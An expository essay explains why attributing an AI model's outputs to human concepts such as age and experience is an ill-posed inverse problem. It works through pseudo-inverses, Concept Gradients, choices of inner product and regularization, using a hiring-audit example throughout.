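# When attributing AI outputs to human concepts is an ill-posed inverse problem

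## Concept attributions and what makes an inverse problem ill-posed

A concept attribution is a number that measures how much a human concept, such as a job applicant's age, contributed to an output of an AI model. The model computes with long lists of unnamed numbers, so auditors use concept attributions to explain its decisions in words that a judge, a regulator or an applicant can follow. Getting from those numbers to a statement about age is an inverse problem, because the auditor works back from an effect to its cause. Many inverse problems, including some in medical imaging and geophysics, are ill-posed. A problem is ill-posed when it has no solution, more than one solution, or a solution that an arbitrarily small error in the data can change by a large amount.

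Suppose an auditor is examining a model that scores job applicants. An older applicant has received a low score, and the auditor wants to know whether the model penalised the applicant's age or experience. If the employer was looking for a junior, the model may have marked down long experience regardless of age. An employer would probably find that explanation easier to defend.

Courts are already close to this question. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). More than 15,000 people have since joined the age claim. In November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group, arguing that there was no evidence that its AI had scored them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks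 Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday's argument concerns who was scored, which is easier to determine than why a particular score was low.

One approach is to change a concept in the input and compare the model's outputs, without examining its internals. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of racial bias in résumé screening, gave language models pairs of résumés that were identical except for the candidate's name, so any systematic difference in the decisions comes from the name. Age is harder to test this way because it is hard to change on its own. A résumé reveals age through graduation dates and career length, so making an applicant twenty years older requires deciding what they did in those years. If they worked, their experience has changed too, and if they didn't, the résumé has a long gap that the model may respond to.

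Asking models for their views on age does not show what moved one applicant's score either, because it reveals only a general leaning. *BiasLab* (2026) tested ten language models with statements about hiring younger and older workers, and nine leaned towards older workers, mostly weakly. Auditors therefore look inside the model.

### A model in two parts

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) writes a model f as two functions applied in sequence, f = g∘h. The function h takes an input x, here a résumé, and computes an activation z = h(x), the vector of numbers that the model produces at a chosen layer. The function g takes the activation and computes the output, here the score. The auditor chooses the layer. In the experiments of *ConSim* (2025), a study of how well concept explanations help someone predict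 a model's answers, it is the penultimate layer of a language classifier, so h does nearly all of the computation.

A concept map is a function that takes an input or an activation and returns the values of one or more concepts. Kůr and colleagues use values from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), but a concept such as age could also be given in years. A concept attribution scores each concept's contribution to one output.

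Age is not a variable in f = g∘h; the auditor introduces it through the concept map. The auditor's position is unusual for an inverse problem, because an auditor with full access can read every weight in the model and rerun it as often as necessary, whereas a geophysicist cannot look inside the Earth. But to work out how the score responds to age, the auditor also needs to know which change in the activation corresponds to a change in age alone. The concept map does not determine this, because it runs from activations to ages, and many different activations can map to the same age.

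### Forward and inverse problems

A forward problem goes from causes to observations. For example, Newton's law gives the gravity at the Earth's surface from the density at every depth. The inverse problem is to find the density from the measured gravity. It has no unique solution, because a ball with its mass concentrated near the centre and a hollow shell of the same mass have the same gravitational field outside. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, describe statistical and causal inference as working forward from theories to their observable consequences and backward from observed effects to the theories compatible with them. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to single neurons. Training starts from a concept, given as labelled examples, and searches for a network that fits it. Naming a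 neuron is the inverse problem, which starts from the network and searches for a concept.

The simplest inverse problems are linear, meaning that a matrix A turns the unknown causes u into the data d. The forward problem is to compute Au, and the inverse problem is to solve Au = d for u.

In 1902 Jacques Hadamard set out the conditions under which a problem is well-posed. A solution must exist for all admissible data, it must be unique, and it must depend continuously on the data, so that small changes in the data make only small changes in the solution. A family of 2×2 matrices shows how each condition fails. Two instruments measure two causes, u₁ and u₂. The first registers all of u₁ and a fraction r of u₂, and the second registers all of u₂ and a fraction r of u₁. The matrix A then has the rows (1, r) and (r, 1), and r measures how far the two instruments overlap.

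Existence fails when r = 1 and the readings are 2 and 3, because both instruments then measure the sum u₁ + u₂, which cannot equal both 2 and 3. Noise or a third cause that the equations leave out can produce such readings. Existence also fails in the hiring audit if two applicants with the same age and experience receive different scores because their degrees differ. No function of age and experience alone can then reproduce the model's scores.

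If r = 1 and both readings are 2, solutions exist but are not unique. The pair (1, 1) fits, and so do (2, 0), (0, 2) and (5, −3). The readings are consistent with any value of u₂, so they can't determine which cause was at work; u₂ may have done everything or nothing. Maclaren and Nicholson use nearly the same example. If only x + y is observable, exchanging the values of x and y doesn't change the observation, so nobody can recover x from it.

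Even at r = 0.9, small changes in the readings can change the solution substantially. Readings of 1.9 and 1.9 have exactly one solution, (1, 1), and readings of 2.0 and 1.8 have exactly one, (2, 0). Changing each reading by about five per cent therefore removes the second cause from the solution. Hadamard's third condition, stability, still holds because the inverse of an invertible matrix is always continuous. Maclaren and Nicholson call such a problem ill-conditioned, and point out that at any precision achievable in practice it may behave just like an ill-posed one.

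### Singular values, null space and the pseudo-inverse

The singular values of A determine how much solving for u can amplify errors in the readings. A maps the vectors of length 1 onto an ellipse, and its singular values are half the lengths of the ellipse's axes. For r = 0.9, they are 1.9 and 0.1. The matrix stretches vectors along (1, 1), where both causes rise together, by a factor of 1.9. It shrinks vectors along (1, −1), where one cause rises as the other falls, to a tenth of their length. Solving for u reverses this, so it multiplies any error in the readings along (1, −1) by ten.

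The condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, here 1.9 / 0.1 = 19. The relative error in the solution is at most the condition number times the relative error in the data. The readings of 2.0 and 1.8 reach that limit. As a vector they differ from (1.9, 1.9) by 5.3 per cent, and the solution moved by 100 per cent, which is 19 times as much. An error of the same size that raises both readings to 2.0 changes the solution by only 5.3 per cent, to about (1.05, 1.05).

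As r approaches 1, the smaller singular value, 1 − r, approaches zero. At r = 0.99 the condition number is 199. At r = 1 the smaller singular value is zero, the condition number is infinite, and the matrix has a null space, the set of changes it maps to zero. Here the null space consists of all multiples of (1, −1), so any amount can be added to u₁ and subtracted from u₂ without changing either reading.

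The matrix has no ordinary inverse at that point. Mathematicians instead use the pseudo-inverse, which returns the vector u that best fits the data in the least-squares sense, or the shortest such vector if there are several. At r = 1 the pseudo-inverse is the two-by-two matrix with ¼ in every position. It turns the readings 2 and 2 into (1, 1), and the contradictory readings 2 and 3 into (1.25, 1.25). The second result amounts to assuming that both instruments should have shown 2.5.

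The pseudo-inverse therefore always gives exactly one answer, but only because whoever applies it has chosen how to compromise between conflicting data and which of the equally good solutions to prefer. Nothing in the readings favours an equal split between the causes, and the split changes with the units. Suppose we record the second cause in units half as large, so that its numbers double and the entries in its column of the matrix shrink from 1 to 0.5. From the readings 2 and 2, the pseudo-inverse then produces (1.6, 0.8), or (1.6, 0.4) in the old units. The first cause now gets four fifths of the credit, although the instruments and readings haven't changed.

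The pseudo-inverse does not make the solution stable, and once the matrix itself is uncertain, Hadamard's third condition fails in the strict sense. With readings of 2.01 and 1.99, the solution is about (2.0, 0.0) at r = 0.99 and about (11, −9) at r = 0.999. Its entries keep growing in magnitude as r approaches 1, but at exactly r = 1 the solution jumps back to (1, 1). An auditor who has to estimate r, the overlap between two concepts, from examples will never know it exactly. Regularization, which trades some fit to the data for a smaller or simpler solution, can prevent the solution from growing this way.

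### Identifiability is not stability

A quantity is identifiable if ideal, unlimited data would determine it uniquely under stated assumptions. It is stable if small changes in the data change it only a little. Maclaren and Nicholson argue against the habit, common in causal inference research, of using "identifiable" to mean "can be estimated from data". They prove that a quantity is identifiable exactly when some estimator returns its true value given the true probability distribution. But that estimator may be discontinuous, in which case it is guaranteed to work only if the distribution is known exactly, and in practice it never is. They reserve the word "estimable" for quantities that satisfy all three of Hadamard's conditions.

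Their main example is recovering a probability density from a cumulative distribution, the function F(y) that gives the probability of a value no greater than y. If F(y) = y between 0 and 1, the density is 1 throughout. Adding a ripple δ sin(y/δ) to F, where δ = 1/(2πn) for some whole number n, changes the density to 1 + cos(y/δ), which swings between 0 and 2. With n = 100, the ripple changes F by less than 0.002 anywhere, and a larger n makes that change as small as one likes without reducing the swings in the density. Each F has exactly one density, so the density is identifiable, but recovering it is unstable unless one rules out such ripples beforehand. Even an average can be unstable, since moving one millionth of the probability to a value of one billion raises the mean by about a thousand.

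An attribution that is stable but not identifiable deserves at least as much suspicion in an audit. If both instruments measure the sum and everyone agrees on the matrix and the units, the pseudo-inverse splits the effect equally every time. Small errors in the readings barely change the result, and a second auditor using the same software will get the same split. Agreement between repeated runs is evidence about the procedure, whose built-in preference produced the split, rather than about how much each concept contributed.

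Collecting more data of the same kind does not shrink a null space. Averaging a million noisy readings of u₁ + u₂ gives a very precise estimate of the sum but no information about the difference between u₁ and u₂. A single reading of u₁ alone would give some. The auditor needs a different kind of measurement, and it is easy to mistake a larger sample for one. For example, a million extra résumés from people whose experience rises in step with their age cannot separate the effects of age and experience, but a few hundred from people who changed careers at fifty might.

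More data doesn't correct a wrong assumption either. Suppose the auditor assumes that the second cause plays no part, so u₂ = 0. With readings of 2 and 2, the solution is u₁ = 2, which is unique and stable and fits the data perfectly. If the true values are (1, 1), each additional reading narrows the margin of error around the wrong number. A test of fit won't expose the mistake, because solutions that differ only along the null space fit equally well, so the auditor has to justify the assumption on other grounds.

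*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) brings these distinctions to research on the insides of neural networks. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain activity that seemed to predict human emotions, because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests they ran. The paper separates four kinds of failure:

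- estimation error, such as variation between random seeds or samples;
- misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly;
- non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well;
- a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made about it.

Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, but better estimates of uncertainty do not by themselves resolve non-identifiability. When explanations are non-identifiable, the paper argues that a method should report all the equally good ones instead of just one. In the two-instrument example, that means reporting the line of solutions u₁ + u₂ = 2.

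Their own experiment shows that a good fit can be poor evidence of what a network computes. They took BERT, a language model, with random rather than trained weights, and recorded its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier trained on those activations could predict, to some extent, whether a review was favourable. The random network had learned nothing about film reviews, but its activations still carried some information about the words, which the classifier could use. Using more sentences would give a more exact measure of the classifier's accuracy, but it would not make that accuracy evidence that the network computes sentiment.

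### What the auditor is solving for

Auditors who speak of "the effect of age" may be solving for quite different unknowns, and the data and assumptions they need differ accordingly.

In the most favourable case, the concept map is known. The auditor already has a function that computes an applicant's age from an activation, and wants to know how fast the score changes with that age. Differentiating the score with respect to the activation is easy, but converting the result into a rate per year of age requires an inverse of the concept map, and there are usually infinitely many. For example, a linear map from an activation with a thousand entries to the two concepts of age and experience has a null space of at least 998 dimensions. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) chooses the pseudo-inverse.

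More often the auditor has only labelled examples, such as résumés marked "over 40" or "under 40", and the unknown is the direction in activation space that corresponds to the label. Kůr and colleagues call this concept detection. In the standard linear version, the auditor looks for a vector w and a constant β such that w·z + β is positive when the concept is present and negative otherwise. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) similarly found directions that correlate with race and gender in the activations of language models used for hiring, and neutralised them while the model was running. Labels can establish that a direction correlates with a concept, but not that the model's score depends on that direction. And if there are fewer labelled résumés than entries in the activation, many different directions will usually sort the résumés equally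 well.

In the least favourable case, the concepts are unknown, and the auditor tries to find the ones the model uses from a large collection of unlabelled activations. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats several popular methods for this as forms of dictionary learning. A dictionary is a set of directions whose weighted sums approximate the activations, and the weights that express one activation are its code. Both are unknown, and the data constrain only their product, just as knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 does not determine whether they are 3 and 4 or 2 and 6. Sparsity or some other restriction is needed to narrow the choice. Even then, the directions have no names. Someone has to look at the inputs on which each direction is strongest and decide what they have in common. In an audit of a model that reads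 résumés, for example, a person would supply the label "age" after reading the résumés for one direction.

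## Attributing an output to given concepts when the concept map has no inverse

An auditor who has a concept map c for age and experience still cannot differentiate the score g(z) directly with respect to age, because the score and age are both functions of the activation z, but the score is not a function of age. *Concept Gradients* (Bai, Yeh and colleagues, 2023) links the two through z.

### From the chain rule to the pseudo-inverse

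In the simplest case, the activation z is a single number and there is one concept c, such as age. If a small increase in z raises the age at a rate of 2 and the score g at a rate of 6, the score rises by 3 per year of age. This is the chain rule, dg/dc = g′(z)/c′(z), and it holds whenever c′(z) is not zero.

Real activations have many entries. The gradient ∇g lists how fast the score changes with each entry. Each row of the matrix J is the gradient of one concept. A small change δ in the activation changes the score by ∇g·δ and the concepts by Jδ. If there are as many concepts as entries and J has an inverse, only one δ produces a given change in the concepts. The attributions are then the entries of the row vector ∇g J⁻¹. Each is the change in the score per unit change in one concept while the other concepts stay fixed.

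With fewer concepts than entries, many different changes in the activation raise the age by one year. To calculate a rate, the auditor has to pick one of them, which amounts to choosing a local inverse of the concept map. This is a smooth function q that takes concept values v close to the applicant's own and returns an activation with those values, so that c(q(v)) = v. Bai and colleagues prove that the derivative Q of any such function has the form

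Q = J⁺ + N,

where J⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of J and every column of N lies in the null space of J. The proof is short. Differentiating c(q(v)) = v gives JQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. The pseudo-inverse also satisfies JJ⁺ = I, as long as no concept's gradient is a weighted sum of the others. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves J(Q − J⁺) = 0, so Q and J⁺ can differ only by something that J maps to zero. The converse holds too: for any such N, J⁺ + N is the derivative of some valid local inverse.

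Each choice of q gives the attributions ∇g J⁺ + ∇g N. Concept Gradient keeps ∇g J⁺ and sets N to zero.

Bai and colleagues defend this choice with an example in which the output is colour minus shape, and colour is the only concept. If shape changes by α for each unit change in colour, the attribution of colour is 1 − α. They regard 1 as the only right answer, because changing colour should not change unrelated factors. This argument is persuasive when colour and shape are separate entries of the vector. In a trained network, however, nobody knows in advance which directions are unrelated to a concept, and the pseudo-inverse treats every direction at right angles to the concept gradients as unrelated.

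### Age and experience

Let the activation have two entries, x₀ and x₁, and let the score be x₀ + x₁. The applicant's age is x₀ and the experience is x₀ + 0.1x₁, all in standardised units. (The numbers come from Bai and colleagues, who do not attach them to hiring.) There are two concepts and two entries, so the concept map has an inverse. Solving for x₁ gives x₁ = 10 × (experience − age), and therefore

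score = −9 × age + 10 × experience.

The joint attribution is −9 for age and +10 for experience. To make the applicant one unit older without changing experience, x₀ has to rise by 1 and x₁ has to fall by 10, so the score falls by 9.

The auditor could also compute the attribution for one concept at a time. For a single concept with gradient ∇c, the pseudo-inverse is ∇c/|∇c|² and the attribution is ∇c·∇g/|∇c|². Age gets +1, and experience gets 1.1/1.01, or about +1.09. The calculation for age raises x₀ by 1 and leaves x₁ unchanged, which also raises experience by 1.

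So one auditor could report that the model penalises age heavily and another that it rewards age slightly, even though both used the same model and concept map and neither made an arithmetical mistake.

The joint attributions are also sensitive to small changes in the concept formulas. The gradients of age and experience, (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), are less than six degrees apart, and the condition number of J is about 20. If the true coefficient in the formula for experience were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the joint attributions would become +11 for age and −10 for experience, so both signs would flip. The separate attributions would barely change, to +1 and +0.89. If the coefficient were exactly zero, age and experience would be the same quantity and the joint attribution would not exist.

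### Testing whether the concepts determine the attribution

We now add a third entry, x₂, which affects the score but neither concept. It might record how up to date the applicant's software skills are. The score becomes x₀ + x₁ + 5x₂, and the concept map no longer has a unique inverse, because the concepts don't determine x₂. If x₂ rises by t with each unit of age, the joint attribution of age is −9 + 5t, so an auditor can get any value by choosing t. The pseudo-inverse sets t = 0 and gives −9 again, while t = 1.8 gives zero and t = 2 gives +1.

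By the theorem, the attributions are the same for every local inverse exactly when ∇g N = 0 for every permitted N. This condition holds exactly when the score's gradient ∇g is orthogonal to the null space of J, or equivalently, when ∇g is a weighted sum of the concept gradients. The weights are then the attributions.

When the test fails, the auditor can split ∇g into a part p inside the span and a remainder r at right angles to it. The ratio |r|²/|∇g|² is the share of the gradient that the concepts leave undetermined. This share is zero in the two-entry example. With the third entry, ∇g = (1, 1, 5) and r = (0, 0, 5), so the share is 25/27, or about 93 per cent. The failure affects every concept on the list, experience as much as age, because the auditor can add a multiple of r to any column of N.

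Most audits with a short list of concepts will probably fail. In a layer with a thousand entries, a gradient pointing in a random direction would have on average 99.8 per cent of its squared length outside the span of two concepts. Trained networks do not have random gradients, but an auditor would need some reason to think that the score depends only on age and experience. Adding concepts enlarges the span, but it also tends to raise the condition number because human concepts overlap, so an auditor who removes the non-uniqueness may get an unstable attribution instead.

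If the test fails, the auditor may still be able to bound the attribution. If they can show that x₂ changes by at most 0.2 in either direction per unit of age, the attribution of age lies between −10 and −8. The sign stays negative as long as t is below 1.8. Evidence for such a limit must come from outside the concept map, such as from pairs of résumés that differ in how recent the skills are.

### Concept activation vectors and the bird experiments

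Concept Gradient generalises the older and more widely used method of concept activation vectors (CAVs). A CAV is a direction v in activation space, usually taken from a linear classifier that separates examples of a concept from other examples. Its sensitivity score is ∇g·v/|v|. If the concept map is linear with gradient v, Concept Gradient gives ∇g·v/|v|², which has the same sign but a different size. The CAV score is the change in the output per unit of distance along v, and Concept Gradient converts this into the change per unit of the concept.

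Bai and colleagues show with a small network that the difference can reverse a ranking. The output is 0.1c₀ + c₁, so c₁ matters ten times as much as c₀. One hidden layer stores c₀ divided by 100, and the next layer multiplies it by 100. With respect to that hidden layer, the gradients are (100, 0) for c₀, (0, 1) for c₁ and (10, 1) for the output. The CAV scores are 10 for c₀ and 1 for c₁, which wrongly ranks c₀ first. Concept Gradient returns 0.1 and 1, matching the coefficients in the output.

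Concept Gradient also did better where the correct answer was known. In an earlier version of the work, Bai and colleagues trained a network on a weighted sum of two sine waves and treated each wave as a concept. The true attributions were the weights, 0.36 and 0.23. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for Concept Gradient and at least 0.035 for CAVs, depending on the layer. But each concept depended on a different input, so the example had no overlapping concepts and no null space.

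Their main experiment used about 11,000 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled by annotators with attributes such as bill shape and eye colour. The researchers dropped rare attributes and used the remaining 112 as concepts. They trained three image classifiers to recognise the species, then fine-tuned each one to predict the attributes, which gave a non-linear concept map. They ranked the attributes by attribution and calculated recall@30, the proportion of the annotated attributes that appeared in the top 30. A random ranking would score about 0.27.

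| Classifier | CAV, per image | Concept Gradient, per image | CAV, per species | Concept Gradient, per species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.556 | 0.612 | 0.619 | 0.790 |
| ResNet50 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.592 | 0.827 |
| VGG16 | 0.525 | 0.637 | 0.628 | 0.872 |

The average gain was 7.9 percentage points per image and 21.7 per species. It came mostly from the concept map, which predicted the attributes with about 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 70 to 73 per cent for the linear map. The pseudo-inverse contributed little. On Inception v3, a plain inner product of the two gradients, with no normalisation, scored 0.601 per image, compared with 0.612 for the pseudo-inverse, and the per-species scores were identical.

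The benchmark measures agreement with annotators, who marked what was in the picture. A method that listed every visible attribute would score perfectly even if the classifier ignored most of them. A second case study, of a model that predicts death after a heart attack, has the same weakness. Concept Gradient gave chronic heart failure an attribution of +3.27, and the CAV method gave it −1.26. Bai and colleagues prefer the positive number because the medical literature describes heart failure as dangerous. The literature is good evidence about patients, but the model may have learned something else, and an auditor would want the attribution to reveal it.

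The results also depend on the auditor's concept map. For attributions computed at the input of Inception v3, recall@30 was 0.872 with a concept model fine-tuned from the classifier itself. Starting the concept model from general-purpose image weights lowered recall to 0.577, although the model still predicted 91.6 per cent of the attributes correctly. Two maps can make the same predictions about which birds have red breasts and still have quite different gradients, and the attribution uses only the gradients.

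### The smallest change depends on how distance is measured

The pseudo-inverse selects the smallest change in the activation that produces the required change in the concepts, as measured by Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared changes in the entries). We can't justify this choice of distance from the model's outputs. Cain (2026) points out in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that if the next step in a network is linear, one can multiply the activations by any invertible matrix and the next weights by its inverse without changing any output.

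Cain did this to a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. All the predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average. The old and new sets of each activation's ten nearest neighbours had an average overlap of 0.72, where 1 means identical sets.

The hiring example behaves the same way. Suppose an engineer stores 10x₀ in place of x₀ and divides the weights applied to it by ten. Every applicant still gets the same score, and the concept map, adjusted to match, returns the same ages and experience. Yet the separate attribution of experience rises from 1.09 to 5.5. The joint attributions in the two-entry example remain −9 and +10, because the map there has an ordinary inverse, which doesn't depend on distance. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the representation and leave an invariant version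 to future work.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain where the dependence comes from in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Computers store a gradient and a change in the activation as lists of the same length, but the two transform differently when the coordinates change. If new coordinates multiply the activation's entries by ten, they also multiply changes in the activation by ten, but they divide gradients by ten. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can turn gradients into changes consistently under every invertible change of coordinates, except the rule that turns everything into zero. A useful conversion also needs an inner product, which is a rule for computing lengths and angles. The pseudo-inverse therefore needs an inner product, because it turns concept gradients into changes in the activation.

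The choice of inner product does not affect whether ∇g lies in the span of the concept gradients, but it does affect the size of the remainder. If the model stored 10x₂ instead of x₂, the remainder's share in the three-entry example would drop from 93 per cent to 11 per cent, though age would be no better determined. A share of exactly zero therefore means the same thing in any coordinates, but a small share is reassuring only if the auditor can justify the choice of inner product.

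One could object that the auditor has a particular trained model, whose coordinates are a fact about it. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that the geometry then belongs to one set of weights, and that anyone who wants to generalise must show that it persists after retraining. They also note that the freedom to change coordinates varies within a network. In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, attention compares vectors to decide which words are relevant to each other. These vectors allow a wide range of coordinate changes that have no effect on the main stream of activations passing from layer to layer. The objection is partly valid for an audit, since the auditor is usually concerned with one deployed model. But a vendor who can raise an attribution fivefold without changing any of the model's decisions has considerable control over the audit.

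A common alternative to Euclidean distance is to whiten the activations, transforming them so that their entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Cain describes whitening as one choice of inner product among many. In the hiring example, the separate attribution of age under whitened distance equals the slope that regressing the score on age across applicants would give if the score were linear. Suppose x₂ falls by 0.4 on average with each unit of age, because older applicants' software skills tend to be less recent, and x₁ is unrelated to both. Whitening then changes the separate attribution of age from +1 to −1 and the joint attribution from −9 to −11. The Euclidean attributions hold skills fixed as the applicant ages, while the whitened ones include the usual decline. A court might want either, so the auditor has to say which kind is being reported.

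### The causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) propose a principle for choosing the inner product. They study the last step of a language model, which uses a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each word in the vocabulary. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ·γ). Multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix A, and λ by the inverse transpose of A, leaves every probability unchanged. Training depends only on these probabilities, so it cannot determine an inner product.

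Their principle is that concepts which can vary freely of each other should be orthogonal. They call such concepts causally separable. Language and gender are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. An inner product that makes every such pair orthogonal is a causal inner product. To find one without listing thousands of concepts, they assume that the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. This leads to the inner product of two word-vector differences u and w

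⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ w,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. For an attribution, this means measuring a change in λ by how unevenly it shifts the scores of all the words in the vocabulary. A change that raises every word's score equally has no effect on the probabilities and counts as zero.

If two concepts are the only ones on the list and are orthogonal under the chosen inner product, their joint and separate attributions are the same. A causal inner product would therefore remove the disagreement between −9 and +1 for any pair of separable concepts. Age and experience may not be separable, because no 25-year-old has thirty years of experience.

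Park and colleagues tested the idea on the language model LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, such as male to female and English to French. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words pointed in a common direction, and most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal. When they moved λ in the gender direction, "queen" became more likely relative to "king", while the odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed.

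They also acknowledge that the principle leaves some choices undecided. In a space with d dimensions, the orthogonality conditions leave d numbers free, and the paper sets them all to 1 without a principle for doing so. The paper also does not cover the intermediate layers, where auditors often look for concepts.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They applied the same kind of whitening to concepts that should not be orthogonal. Words for joy came out nearly orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories made of unrelated objects behaved the same way, and so did real categories when random numbers replaced the trained word vectors. This is expected in high dimensions, because the cosine between two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions is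 typically about 0.02, and whitening pushes vectors further apart. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) similarly found that, with whitened activations from two language models, the vectors for a mathematical concept and for the broader concept that contains it were nearly orthogonal, much like those of unrelated concepts.

Near-orthogonality is therefore weak support for the causal inner product. The change in "queen" and "king" is better support, because it concerns the model's output. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) searched for interpretable directions in a language model's word vectors and found no coherent ones unless it whitened the vectors first. This is some evidence against Euclidean distance, but it doesn't establish that the causal inner product is the right replacement.

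All three original authors have since adopted a different distance measure. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) measures a change in λ by how far it shifts the model's predicted probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. For small changes, this replaces the random sample of words used for Cov(γ) with words weighted by their probability in the current context, so the inner product varies from one text to the next. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found, somewhat encouragingly, that a geometry derived from activations and one derived from outputs resembled each other more than either resembled the Euclidean one.

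Measuring distance by outputs would be a poor choice for a hiring model that produces a single score, because any change that doesn't affect the score would have zero length. If the span test fails, there is always a way to change the age without changing the score, so the smallest change in age would be one that doesn't affect the score. The attribution of age would then be zero for every such model, including one that discriminates.

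### Joint or separate attribution

On the bird photographs, Bai and colleagues also found that attributing Inception v3's output to all 112 attributes jointly, rather than to each separately, lowered recall@30 from 0.612 to 0.345 per image and from 0.783 to 0.409 per species. They recommend separate attribution because it agrees better with human labels.

There are at least two possible reasons why the joint scores are not far above chance. Many bird attributes occur together, so J is probably badly conditioned and the joint attributions may consist largely of amplified errors. Joint attribution can also give a negative number to an attribute that the bird has, as it does to age when the score is x₀ + x₁. The benchmark would count that as a mistake even if the number were correct.

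With separate attribution, the auditor does not need a complete list of concepts, and the result for age does not change when someone adds education to the list. Small errors in the concept map also have little effect on the result, as the hiring example showed. But adding separate attributions together counts shared effects twice. If x₀ rises by 1 and x₁ stays the same, age and experience both rise by 1. Adding their separate attributions, +1 and +1.09, gives a predicted rise of 2.09 in the score, but the actual rise is 1. Adding the joint attributions, −9 and +10, gives the correct rise.

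Separate attribution also fails the span test more often, because a single concept's gradient spans only a line. In the two-entry example, the pair of concepts passes the test, but age alone fails because half of the squared length of ∇g lies outside the line its gradient spans. The +1 is stable, but its value depends on Euclidean distance as much as on the model.

The argument for joint attribution is that it compares cases that match on the other concepts. Someone who alleges age discrimination usually wants to know how the model would treat an older applicant with the same experience. Park and colleagues similarly define a steering direction as one that changes one concept and leaves every separable concept alone. They show that if there are enough such concepts to form a basis of the space, this requirement determines the direction up to its length, without an inner product.

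The comparison may involve applicants who do not exist. In the example, making someone one unit older at constant experience lowers x₁ by 10. If x₁ ranges from −3 to 3 among real applicants, the model has never received such an input. Smaller changes in age avoid this, but then the −9 describes only applicants who differ slightly in age. Joint attribution also depends on which concepts are listed. The attribution to age is +1 when age is the only concept, and adding experience changes it to −9. If one concept on the list is an exact combination of the others, no local inverse exists.

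Joint attribution is the relevant calculation for the claim that a model marked an applicant down for age and not for experience, because the separate numbers mix the two. An auditor who uses it should also report the condition number and the result of the span test. If the concept map is too imprecise to tell a coefficient of 0.1 from −0.1, the auditor cannot say whether the model penalises age. The auditor can still say that the score rises by 1 when age and experience each rise by one unit, because both coefficients give that result (−9 + 10 with the first and 11 − 10 with the second).

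## How regularization selects one attribution, and the bias it adds

Regularization is the usual remedy for unstable results such as the joint attribution of −9 for age and +10 for experience. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Melnyk and Neumayer, 2026) describes it as choosing one solution from many based on prior assumptions. The most common assumption is that the solution is small. In the hiring example, that assumption alone can change the attribution for age from a heavy penalty to a slight reward.

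### Ridge and truncation as filters

The joint attributions form a vector a with one entry per concept. They solve the equation Jᵀa = ∇g, where Jᵀa is the sum of the concept gradients weighted by the attributions. Tikhonov regularization, which statisticians call ridge regression, instead minimises

|Jᵀa − ∇g|² + λ|a|².

The first term measures how badly the attributions reproduce the score's gradient, and the second measures how large they are. The auditor chooses the penalty λ, which sets the balance between the two. For any positive λ, there is a unique minimum at a = (JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹J∇g, even if two concepts are identical.

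For the hiring example, the age attribution works out as

(λ − 0.09) / (λ² + 2.01λ + 0.01).

The denominator is always positive, so the attribution is negative for penalties below 0.09 and positive above. The last two columns of the table give the effects that the attributions imply x₀ and x₁ have on the score. Both true effects are 1.

| Penalty λ | Age | Experience | Implied effect of x₀ | Implied effect of x₁ |
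|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | +10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | −2.6 | +3.7 | 1.03 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | +0.05 | +0.95 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | +0.30 | +0.40 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

At a penalty of 0.1, the attributions reproduce the effect of x₀ almost perfectly and miss about nine tenths of the effect of x₁.

The singular values of J explain the pattern: they are about 1.42 for the direction in which both attributions rise together and 0.07 for the direction in which age falls as experience rises. Ridge multiplies the unpenalised solution's component along each direction by a filter factor, σ²/(σ² + λ), where σ is the singular value. At λ = 0.1 the factor is 0.95 for the strong direction and 0.05 for the weak one. In the unpenalised solution, the strong direction contributes only +0.52 to age and +0.53 to experience, while the weak direction contributes −9.52 and +9.47, nearly all of which ridge removes.

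Truncating the singular values is a blunter filter. *TRIPs-Py* (2024), a guide to regularization software, gives the filter factors as 1 for the largest singular values and 0 for the rest. In the hiring example, truncation leaves +0.52 and +0.53. The cut-off is obvious with only two singular values, but *The Image Deblurring Problem* (2022) notes that in discretised ill-posed problems they usually approach zero without a gap to mark the cut-off.

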